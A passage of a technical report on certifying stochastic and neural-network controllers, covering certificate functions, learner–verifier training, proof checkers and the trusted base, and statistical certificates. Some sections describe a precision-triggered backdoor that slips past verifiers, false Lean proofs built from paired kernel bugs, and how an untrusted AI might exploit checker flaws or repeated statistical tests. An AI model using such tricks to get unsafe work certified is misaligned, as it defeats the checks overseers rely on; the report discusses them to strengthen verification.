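Laurenti and Lahijanian show that certificate functions and finite abstractions both approximate the same backward calculation. The exact calculation would work back from the end of the period, one step at a time, to find the probability of failure from every state. An abstraction groups the states into cells and does the calculation for each cell, using the worst state in it. A certificate with a single function replaces all the steps with one inequality and the allowance c.

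They compare the two on a quantity that starts within ±0.25 and changes at each step by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It has to stay within ±1 for ten steps, and nothing pulls it back towards zero.

| Method | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Neural network as certificate | 19.8% |
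| Abstraction with 20 cells | about 25% |
| Abstraction with 100 cells | 2.5% |
| True value | 1.2% |

Raising the degree from 4 to 16 hardly helps, probably because a single value of c still has to cover every state and every step. The abstraction keeps improving as the cells get smaller, and Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that it converges to the true value. They also prove that a certificate with a single function has no such guarantee in general. Xue's result for continuous time is consistent with this because its certificates can vary over time.

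The toy battery gives the same ranking. The earlier abstraction with 200 cells bounds the risk below two in ten million, while the best certificate of the form exp(ax²) gives a bound of four in a million. The certificate takes a few lines of algebra, whereas the abstraction requires solving about 12,000 small optimisation problems, one for each cell at each second, which a laptop can do very quickly.

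Abstraction becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and five variables can already require the 10 billion cells mentioned earlier. Certificates postpone this problem but don't remove it. A polynomial of degree 6 in five variables has only 462 coefficients, but one of degree 24, which the aircraft needed with a single function, has 118,755. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of coefficients, so the search would take about 17 million times as long at degree 24 as at degree 6. Using a separate function for every step keeps the degree low, but in the worst case it multiplies the computation by the cube of the number of functions, which is more than 200,000 for the battery's 61 functions.

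For a system with up to three or four variables, abstraction is usually the better choice if the exact probability of failure matters. It also handles complicated temporal requirements and the choice among a controller's possible actions well. Certificate functions make more sense when there are more variables, the equations are polynomials or close to them, and the true risk is far enough below the limit that a loose bound is enough. They also suit requirements with no time limit, where a backward calculation has no final time to start from.

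Engineers can also combine the two methods by using an abstraction for the few variables that matter most, such as the frequency and the battery's charge, and certificates for the parts around them, then connecting the results with assume-guarantee proofs. If the equations are too complicated for polynomials, as they usually are when the controller is a neural network, a second neural network can serve as the certificate function.

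## Training a controller that can be certified

When a controller is a neural network, researchers can rarely work out by hand a formula for the expected change in a certificate function. They therefore train a second network as the certificate, alternating between training and verification, much as ARIA would have done for controllers under its gatekeeper plan.

This method is called counterexample-guided synthesis, and computer scientists first used it to write ordinary programs automatically. Abate says that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier works on a surprising range of problems, though the idea sounds odd. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the method as the state of the art for certificates that bound the probability of reaching a target safely.

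### The learner–verifier loop

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, gave the first version of the loop that could prove such a probability for general nonlinear systems with random disturbances and no time limit. It works as follows:

1. Train a controller by ordinary trial and error, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for entering an unsafe state.
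2. Spread a grid of sample states over the system's whole range and train the certificate network on them.
3. Have the verifier check the certificate's conditions at every state, including those between the samples.
4. If the conditions hold everywhere, stop and return the controller with its certificate.
5. If they fail somewhere, add the failing states to the samples, make the grid finer, train both networks again and go back to step 3.

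If time runs out, the program answers "unknown".

The training needs a loss function, a number that is zero when the samples meet all the conditions and grows as they violate them. Suppose the system should reach its target safely with probability p, and scale the reach-avoid certificate V so that it is at most 1 at every starting state. V must then be at least L = 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state and fall on average until the system reaches the target. The loss is the sum of three terms:

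- the largest value of [V(x) − 1]₊ among the starting samples
- the largest value of [L − V(x)]₊ among the unsafe samples
- the average of [E V(x′) − V(x) + m]₊ over the samples outside the target

where [y]₊ means y if y is positive and zero otherwise. E V(x′) is the expected value of V one step later, which the program estimates by averaging over random disturbances, and m is a safety margin to allow for the states between samples. Žikelić and colleagues also penalise networks whose output changes too steeply, because these are harder to verify. The controller affects only the last of the three terms, through the next state x′.

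### One round with the battery

Suppose the battery starts up to 0.1 Hz off target. It must return to within 0.06 Hz before leaving the ±0.2 Hz band, with a probability of at least 75%, so L is 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the certificate be V = 100x² and let the controller remove only 5% of the deviation each second. V is then 1 at a deviation of 0.1 Hz and 4 at 0.2 Hz, as required, and its expected change in one second is

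0.04 − 9.75x².

If the samples outside the target are at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 Hz, V falls on average at all three. With no margin m, the loss is then zero and training stops. But the verifier finds that V rises slightly on average at deviations between 0.06 and 0.064 Hz, and returns 0.06 Hz as a counterexample. V rises there by 0.0049 on average, so adding it as a fourth sample raises the loss to about 0.0012.

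Training now changes the controller to remove 10% of the deviation. The expected change becomes 0.04 − 19x², which is negative everywhere outside the target, so the verifier accepts the certificate and the 75% guarantee holds for the battery.

The original controller was good enough, since it would have succeeded well over 95% of the time. The counterexample showed only that V = 100x² couldn't prove this. The loop could have searched for a better certificate, but instead it changed the controller to use the battery more heavily so that the poor certificate would hold.

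### Between the samples

Several methods can check the infinitely many states between samples. The amount of computation they need can differ greatly, even for the repaired battery controller.

A satisfiability solver searches for a deviation between 0.06 and 0.2 Hz at which 0.04 − 19x² is zero or more, and either finds one or proves that none exists. This is easy for a short polynomial but harder for a neural network. Neurons of the most common type are either on or off, so a layer of 128 can have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the solver may have to consider many of them. Some solvers also allow a small numerical tolerance and can return false counterexamples, which lead to unnecessary training.

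Interval bound propagation is much faster. It replaces a single input with a range, such as all deviations from 0.10 to 0.12 Hz, and works out a range for the output of each neuron in turn. The resulting bounds are always correct but often loose. For example, over the interval from 0.06 to 0.2 Hz, V is at least 0.36 now, and its expected value a second later is at most 3.28. These figures allow V to rise by up to 2.92, although it falls at every deviation in the interval. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest present value with the highest future value, which occur at different deviations.

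Smaller intervals reduce this error. Proving that the battery's V always falls takes 50 equal intervals. Branch and bound splits only the intervals it can't yet settle, so it needs just 16, of different widths. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how to use alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading tool of this kind, for control problems. The tool encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines, which gives tighter bounds than intervals alone.

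Žikelić and colleagues' verifier checks the falling condition only at grid points, but requires V to fall by an extra margin there. The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the verifier requires

E V(x′) < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system's equation and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most τL_V. Because both the state and the controller's action change, the next state moves by at most τL_f(L_π + 1), and V at the next state changes by at most L_V times that amount. The margin covers both changes in V.

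For the battery, K is about 84 if V stays at 4 outside the band. V falls by only 0.0284 at 0.06 Hz, so this method needs about 200 grid points to prove what branch and bound proved with 16 intervals. It needs so many because it uses a bound on the steepness of V at the edge of the band everywhere else too.

When V is a neural network, the verifier also has to bound its expected value. It divides the possible disturbances into small ranges, finds an upper bound on V for each, and weights each bound by the probability of its range. Every state therefore needs many calculations, and a system with several independent disturbances needs a grid over those too.

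As with finite abstractions, adding variables soon makes the grid too large to check. With 100 cells per axis, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. A computer checking a million cells per second would take about 12 days for six variables and three million years for ten.

### Certificates for very small risks

Proving that a risk is very small raises a separate problem. Proving a 99.9999% chance of success requires V to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at unsafe states. In the battery's recovery task, the starting and unsafe states are only 0.1 Hz apart, so V must climb by about ten million per hertz on average. A Lipschitz check of such a steep function would need an extremely fine grid.

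Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, solve this by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The network's output then has to rise only from 0 to about 14. The earlier battery certificate exp(300x²) shows why this is easier, since its logarithm is just 300x². The falling condition becomes

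log E exp(V(x′)) < V(x)

which means that exp(V) must fall on average. This is stricter than requiring V itself to fall, but the gain from the smaller range is much greater. In one of their examples, the logarithm allows a grid more than 60 times coarser along every axis, which means over 200,000 times fewer cells in three dimensions.

Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the limits for each layer of the network, which assumes that the worst case in one layer always feeds into the worst case in the next. Their method accounts for how much each neuron affects the final output. For a small example network, it cuts the constant from 10 to 4.

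### Building the proof into training

Alternating between checking and retraining can waste time, because fixing one set of counterexamples may create another. Two papers put the verifier's bounds into the loss function instead. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into cells and calculates the worst possible violation in each. Its loss adds up these violations rather than those at sampled points, so when the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does the same for barrier certificates. It encloses the possible outputs in geometric shapes called zonotopes, and it outperformed earlier methods on most benchmarks.

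Kong and colleagues work with systems that change continuously under random noise. The condition for these systems is on the expected rate of change of V, which depends on V's slope and curvature. They write this rate as another neural network that shares V's weights, so the same software can bound it.

Every so often, their program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass comfortably, so it needs far fewer cells than a uniform grid would. They prove that if a network meets the conditions by some margin, its loss will reach zero once the cells are small enough, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

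### What has been certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested their loop on three two-variable systems, with a limit of three hours per run. It certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task with two obstacles.

Some experiments started from deliberately undertrained controllers. When the loop could train only the certificate, it failed on all three systems. When it could change the controller too, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore repair some bad controllers, but it needs a reasonable one to start from.

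Later methods have proved much higher probabilities or handled slightly larger systems.

| System | Variables | Certified chance of success | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 2 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes | Badings and colleagues |
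| Lorenz system, which is chaotic | 3 | 95% | 4 hours | Kong and colleagues |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours | Kong and colleagues |
| Geometric Brownian motion, certificate only | 5 | 95% | 32 hours | Kong and colleagues |

The times are not directly comparable, because the two teams used different computers and Badings and colleagues studied systems that change in steps rather than continuously. Their times also leave out training the initial controller.

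Their method failed to certify the planar robot at 99.9999%. In preliminary tests on a system with four variables, it certified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. It worked with controllers from several standard training algorithms, although no single combination of settings suited every problem.

The aircraft is the most realistic example. Its controller has to take a model of NASA's XV-15 from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances. Every simulated run succeeded, but the certificate guarantees only that the probability of success is at least 95%. Kong and colleagues chose that target in advance, so a higher figure may be provable.

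Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process that is easy to extend to more variables, so it is useful for measuring how a method scales. Going from four variables to five multiplied the time by 27. If the time rose by the same factor again, six variables would take more than a month.

Kong and colleagues also certified a ten-variable version in about a minute and a half, but with a weaker guarantee. They sampled a million states and adjusted the last layer of the certificate network so that every sample met the conditions. This gives extremely high statistical confidence that the conditions hold in all but about 0.013% of the state space. In ten dimensions, that remainder could be a box spanning about 41% of the range of every variable. If the conditions fail in that region, the certificate proves nothing about the probability of success.

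Better comparisons could come from ARCH, an annual competition in which developers run verification tools on shared benchmarks. It has a category for stochastic models, and Abate and 16 co-authors wrote its 2025 report. Methods that train a controller and certificate together are harder to compare. Kong and colleagues say no existing method addresses quite the same problem as theirs.

Real systems have many more variables than any in the table. Describing the motion of a rigid aircraft takes 12, before counting its engines, control surfaces and sensors. A car on a flat road needs six for its position, direction and motion, and at least four more for every other car nearby. In a simple model of a power grid, each generator has a rotor angle and a speed, so a hundred generators need 200 variables. Even dividing the range of each variable into two would produce more than 10⁶⁰ cells.

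### Composing smaller proofs

One way around this limit is to divide a task into stages. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated agent that had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls while random disturbances pushed it. A single controller occasionally hit a wall, and the original loop couldn't certify it at all.

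They then trained a separate controller and certificate for each move between rooms. The program searched for a route made of moves it could certify, and found one with three stages, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Each stage ends in the region where the next begins, so multiplying the three figures gives a 33% guarantee for the whole journey.

This is better than no guarantee but far too low for a safety-critical system. To keep the total risk at one in a million, three equally risky stages would each need a risk of about one in three million. The simplest division of the task also failed because the program couldn't certify the route through the bottom right room, so an engineer who had picked that route by hand would have ended up without a certificate.

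The same paper tightens the bound for each stage. Suppose V falls by at least 1% on average at every step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. The risk is then at most 0.99ᴺ/L instead of 1/L. With L = 100 and N of about 200, this cuts the bound from 1% to 0.13%. The tighter bound requires a limit on how far the system can move in one step, so it wouldn't apply to the toy battery's Gaussian disturbances.

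Dividing a system into components can save even more computation. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) turn the assume-guarantee reasoning described earlier into exact rules. Engineers prove that each component stays safe for another step if its inputs meet its assumptions, and that its outputs meet certain guarantees while it is safe. They then check that these guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply each component's assumptions about its inputs.

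Consider a chain of 100 grid areas. Each second, the frequency deviation in each area becomes 80% of its present value, plus 5% of each neighbour's deviation, plus a disturbance of at most 0.02 Hz. If an area and its neighbours are all within ±0.2 Hz, the largest possible next deviation is

0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.2 Hz.

Each area therefore stays in the band for another second as long as its neighbours are in the band now, so if all 100 start inside, they stay inside for ever. On a grid with 100 cells per axis, each area's proof would involve three variables and so need a million cells, making 100 million for the whole chain. A single proof covering all 100 areas together would need 10²⁰⁰ cells.

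Capucci and Myers extend this method to systems that should settle after a disturbance. Each component has a Lyapunov function that tends to fall, although inputs from its neighbours can raise it. Connecting components uses up some of the surplus fall, which Capucci and Myers call slack, and the proof works only if enough remains. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves a related theorem for combining several certificates for the same system into one, even if one is a barrier function and another a Lyapunov function.

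These results don't yet show how to combine numerical risks. Capucci and Myers leave practical software and supermartingales to future work. Engineers could add up the components' risks, as with the battery and its meter, but if the total risk were limited to one in a million, each of 100 equally risky components would be allowed a risk of only one in 100 million.

### Smaller models and filters

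Another option is to certify a model with fewer variables and treat everything it leaves out as a source of error. The XV-15 test uses a reduced model of this kind, with three variables that describe only the aircraft's longitudinal motion. Applying the guarantee to a real flight would require a separate proof that rolling and sideways motion can't invalidate it.

Similarly, a grid's frequency differs slightly from place to place. Suppose engineers prove that no area is ever more than 0.02 Hz from the average, and the battery responds to that average. They could then certify that the average stays within ±0.18 Hz, which would keep every area within ±0.2 Hz. With the earlier certificate exp(300x²), this raises the bound on the probability of failure within a minute from 0.006% to 0.06%. That increase may be worth accepting to replace hundreds of variables with one, but proving the 0.02 Hz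 limit could be as hard as the original problem.

Engineers can also leave the neural network out of the proof by passing its commands through a small filter, a simple run-time shield. For the battery, the filter could accept any correction between 20% and 180% of the present deviation and replace anything else with 20%. At most 80% of the deviation then remains before the next disturbance. The expected value of exp(300x²) depends only on the size of what remains, so the 0.006% bound holds for any network. Engineers can therefore use a network of any size and retrain it without a new proof.

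Whenever engineers can describe a suitable set of safe actions, this approach is better than certifying the network. For the battery, they need one short rule. For a car in traffic, the safe actions depend on the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, so the large number of variables still complicates the proof, even though the network no longer does.

### The cost in performance

Researchers usually report the certified probability and the computing time, but not how much performance they gave up to get the certificate. Kong and colleagues' certified controllers completed their task in every simulated run, but the main results don't show whether an uncertified controller would have been faster or used less energy. The cancelled machine-learning part of ARIA's programme was meant to make that kind of comparison.

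Training a controller for certification will probably reduce its performance somewhat, because penalising steep networks discourages sudden, forceful responses, which are sometimes the best ones. The loop may also change a good controller because its certificate is poor, as it did with the battery. In Badings and colleagues' tests, controllers given a larger amount of ordinary training tended to take slightly longer to verify, possibly because they had specialised too much in maximising their reward.

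The filtered battery gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Its original controller responds to every deviation, however small, which wears out the battery. The deviation is within ±0.05 Hz about 87% of the time, so engineers might prefer the battery to rest in that range and remove a fifth of any larger deviation. With the certificate exp(300x²), this change raises the bound on the probability of leaving the ±0.2 Hz band within a minute about sixfold, from 0.006% to 0.036%. Some of that increase may be due to the certificate rather than a real rise in risk, and a better certificate might let the battery rest while weakening the guarantee less.

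## Checking the certificate

The programs that train neural certificates also check them, and these programs are complicated. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that tools for verifying neural networks run to more than 20,000 lines of code, and that there have been several reports of such tools calling an unsafe network safe. When a tool finds a violation, it returns an input that causes the violation, and anyone can confirm the result by running that input through the network. When it finds none, it usually returns only "unsat" (unsatisfiable), with no evidence.

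The field's annual competition accepts such answers. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. But the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they rely on rival tools to find a counterexample to a false "unsat". This is a reasonable way to rank tools, but it gives little assurance to a grid operator, who has to worry about the errors that no rival tool catches.

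It is safer for the tool, or an AI system, to supply a witness, as the certifying programs described earlier do, because people then need to trust only a small checker and not the prover.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that has to be right before an accepted proof tells anyone something about the deployed controller.

| Component | Must people trust it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
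| World model and specification | Yes | An error here means the proof supports the wrong claim |
| Axioms | Yes | A false axiom can make anything provable |
| Checker | Yes | A faulty checker may accept a false proof |
| Compiler and hardware that run the checker | Yes | They might not do what the checker's code requires |
| Match between the verified network and the deployed one | Yes | The proof may concern a different network |
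| AI system or solver that found the proof | No | The checker rejects its mistakes |
| Data and method used to train the controller | No | The proof covers the finished network, however it came about |

The need for the verified and deployed networks to match is easy to overlook. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard format for the verifier and run it with a third program. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which what the network computes can change between these steps, such as a different convention for padding the edges of an image. For the battery, the deployed software might supply the frequency deviation in millihertz to a network verified for inputs in hertz. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to the battery's behaviour.

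TorchLean reduces this risk by using one definition of the network, written in the proof language Lean, to run it, train it and prove facts about it. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks their certificates against that definition. But the proofs don't cover its fast graphics-card routines, so these are still part of the trusted base.

### Proof logs and branch-and-bound trees

A small example shows what a solver's proof log contains. Suppose a network with a single neuron controls the battery. For a deviation x between 0 and 0.2 Hz, the battery removes 0.1x, plus a further 0.2(x − 0.05) if x is above 0.05. The claim is that the deviation remaining before the next disturbance is always less than 0.16 Hz. The proof assumes that at least 0.16 Hz remains and splits into two cases.

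- **Neuron off (x ≤ 0.05):** the remainder is 0.9x. Multiplying x ≤ 0.05 by 0.9 shows that the remainder is at most 0.045, which contradicts the assumption.
- **Neuron on (0.05 ≤ x ≤ 0.2):** the remainder is 0.7x + 0.01. Multiplying x ≤ 0.2 by 0.7 and adding 0.01 shows that it is at most 0.15, another contradiction.

The log needs to record only the split and the multipliers 0.9 and 0.7. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for any set of linear inequalities with no solution. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies and adds. It can use exact fractions, and its running time per case grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows.

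For a larger network, the splits form a branch-and-bound tree with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch, and this tree can become enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes a way to remove unnecessary proof steps, which cut proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%.

The verifier Marabou was the first to produce proofs of this kind. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tested the feature on 180 questions about 45 networks, but the proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing stage. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's original checker used rounded arithmetic, so it could make numerical errors of its own.

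In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote a checker for neural network verification proofs in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic and comes with a proof that it is correct, but it runs somewhat more slowly. For a safety certificate, the added assurance is worth the slower speed, because engineers can run the check overnight.

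### Proof assistants and their bugs

A proof assistant such as Lean can express why a supermartingale limits the probability of failure, which linear inequalities can't. It lets people or AI systems write almost any mathematical argument as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. For the battery, someone would have to prove the general bound (V(start) + cN)/L only once. Each new certificate would then need only a proof that its function meets the three conditions.

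Kernels are small, but they can still have bugs. In July 2026, the Lean project fixed a bug that could make its kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin found it with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect users who followed the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs, which uses a tool called comparator. Six days later, the project fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that got past comparator as well.

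The usual protection is to run several independently written kernels and look for disagreements. In this case it failed at first. *Postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes how a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two kernels.

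A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to hit a different bug in each of two kernels. But a capable AI system trying to get its proof accepted can search for such a pair of bugs, so engineers can't estimate the chance that both kernels fail by multiplying their failure rates. Under ARIA's original plan, an AI system too dangerous to deploy would have written the proofs, so the checker would have had to withstand this kind of attack. Developers can also use these AI abilities to strengthen checkers. In September, the Lean team fixed three more kernel faults that AI-driven testing had found, and added further defensive checks.

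Lean users can also enlarge the trusted base themselves, with an option that speeds up long calculations by running compiled code instead of checking each step in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text that gave an empty result in Lean's logic but the whole text when compiled. The security company used that contradiction to derive a few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, although Lean's list of axioms for the proof showed that it relied on the compiler. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

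Certifying a controller can mean checking thousands of cells in the kernel, which is slow. A separate verified checker for simple proof logs is a better solution than the shortcut.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of additions, which can change with the hardware or the number of inputs processed together.

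Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to build an attack. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The sum's result depends on which precision the computer is using, and a hidden mechanism uses that result to change the network's answers. One version was right 98.11% of the time in double precision and 0.11% of the time in single precision. Another version, running on a graphics card, was almost always wrong when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received them in batches of ten.

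Researchers tested eight verification methods in ten configurations. All of them missed the backdoor when it was triggered by a numerical precision different from the verifier's. The verifiers had correctly analysed the ideal network, which differs from the network that would be deployed.

A formally verified checker that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds its calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a verified program that certifies that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's classification. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes far too small to matter.

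Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding a million to each neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. The addition and subtraction almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision they leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy hardly changed, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images for changes of the standard size. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar network that classified colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

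Rounding therefore poses little risk for an honest engineer with a normal network, but much more when an untrusted AI system chooses the weights, as it would have done in ARIA's plan.

Murray corrects for this by proving a limit on the rounding error and requiring that much extra margin. For the original digit network, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For the colour photographs it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measurements made before deployment raised it to 27.52%. In double precision, the extra margin did not lower the share. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is separate Python code that has not been proved correct.

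The toy battery needs very little extra margin for rounding. If someone proves that rounding never shifts the next deviation by more than a millionth of a hertz, adding that shift to the disturbance raises the earlier 0.006% bound by less than one part in a million. The filter from the previous section makes the proof easier. It accepts only safe corrections, so engineers need to analyse rounding only in the filter's few operations, not inside the network.

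Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the deployment environment completely and having the verifier follow that environment's order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors. In ARIA's 2025 call for software teams, Dalrymple proposed compiling each controller into a package with high assurance that it computes exactly the verified function.

Rounding complicates counterexamples as well. Earlier competitions allowed them to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly, when run on a standard program, before it can refute another tool's answer.

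### Proof and statistical confidence

A proof needs equations, but sometimes engineers have only recordings of what a system did. In that case, they can offer a statistical certificate, such as "with 99.9% confidence over the sampled data, the failure probability is below p". The 99.9% refers to the sampling, and means that if engineers repeated the exercise many times with fresh data, at most about one in a thousand repetitions would produce a false bound.

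If no trial fails, the earlier rule of 3/n becomes 6.9/n at this confidence level. Establishing a bound of one in a million for the battery's 60-second runs would therefore take 13 years instead of six.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, fit a barrier function to the data instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their simplest method would work like this for the battery:

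1. Start the system at a random deviation within ±0.1 Hz and record the deviation one second later. Repeat this N times, independently.
2. Find a barrier function that meets its conditions for every recorded pair.
3. Calculate α = (2/N)(ln(1/β) + m), where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the function and β is the permitted chance of misleading data.

With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new random trial breaks the conditions is at most α. For three coefficients and 99.9% confidence, 20 million trials give an α of about one in a million. Running those trials on a single system takes 231 days.

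However, α is an average over starting deviations, and some could be much riskier than others. As with the village millionaires, at most one starting deviation in 1,000 can have more than a one in 1,000 chance of leaving the ±0.2 Hz band in the next second. In the toy model the true chance is never above about one in a billion, so the statistical claim is extremely weak by comparison.

The certificate also covers only one second. Wu and colleagues argue that longer guarantees are generally infeasible without further knowledge of the system, such as a limit on how sharply its behaviour can change. They propose reapplying the one-second guarantee at each step. But the exceptional starting points could form a strip 0.0002 Hz wide, and the certificate doesn't rule out the controller steering into it.

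The sampling is also hard to arrange, because consecutive readings from a working grid aren't independent and nobody can reset a national grid to a random frequency 20 million times. The method is more practical for a simulator whose code is secret or too complicated to analyse.

A statistical certificate also gives less protection against an untrusted AI system. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 unsafe controllers and engineers test each with 99.9% confidence. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 63%. With a sound checker, the number of attempts makes no difference. Engineers using statistical tests can correct for repeated attempts by requiring 99.9999% confidence in each test, which raises the number of trials in the example only from 20 million to 34 million. But they have to count every attempt, and even specialists make mistakes in this kind of accounting. Wu and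 colleagues correct a theorem in one earlier paper and question another for using the same allowance for error at several stages.

### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | An automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
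| 5 | The same, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every possibility if it ran for ever |
| 7 | The same, directed first at the likeliest failures |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Statistical certificates with a sample-size formula fit best at Level 8. A machine-checked supermartingale certificate is at Level 9, and the battery's bound from exp(300x²) reaches Level 10 because its proof takes only a few lines. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. ARIA's programme aimed for Levels 6 to 9, so certificates at Levels 6 and 7 would have fallen short of that standard.

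The scale doesn't take the trusted base into account. A verifier with 20,000 lines of unchecked code is at Level 9 if its method is sound on paper. A Level 8 test on the actual battery could deserve more confidence, because it includes the real rounding, wiring and software.

### A proof database for AI agents

ARIA wants to build a shared database in which many AI agents can work on models, specifications and proofs at once. Its 2025 call offered £14.2m for the database and the programme's user interfaces. The database was meant to check evidence such as solver logs, neural barrier certificates, branch-and-bound trees and Lean proofs.

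In the design Ammann explains in her 2026 thesis, the database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and would check new material without rechecking everything else. Each agent would work on its own copy and share changes later, so none would have to wait for the others. The database would also keep failed attempts and counterexamples for later searches.

Tracking versions is essential here. If one agent widens the battery's permitted band while another is proving that the battery stays inside it, the second agent's proof will be valid but out of date. A shared store also makes a checker bug more damaging. If the database contains one false theorem, other agents can combine it with true ones to prove anything. The recorded history would help engineers find every result that depended on the false theorem, but they would first have to notice that it was false. Regularly rechecking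 the whole database with a different kernel seems well worth the computing time.

No working version of the database appears to be public. The public tools, such as CatColab and Petrinaut, are mainly for building and simulating models. Work on the database was due to start in June 2025 and last 27 months.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems can now write formal proofs larger than any human team has attempted. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 1,000 lines every working day would take a person about 50 years.

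In Murray's work, AI tools helped develop the main ideas and write the formal proofs. Murray checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, because the proof assistant could check the rest. Ammann expects safety work to shift in this way, towards auditing specifications and assumptions.

People still have to check that a proof proves the right statement, and how much work that takes depends on the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can easily confirm that the 13-million-line proof is for that statement. The model and specification of a national grid could fill thousands of lines, and making proofs easier to produce wouldn't make those lines easier to check.

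## Monitoring the certified system

A certificate can't cover a meter that breaks after installation or grid changes that its model leaves out. ARIA's plan for physical systems therefore includes checks while the system runs. In Ammann's design, one certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. As with the filter on the battery's commands, the proof holds whatever the main controller does, provided the monitor steps in soon enough.

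### The Simplex architecture

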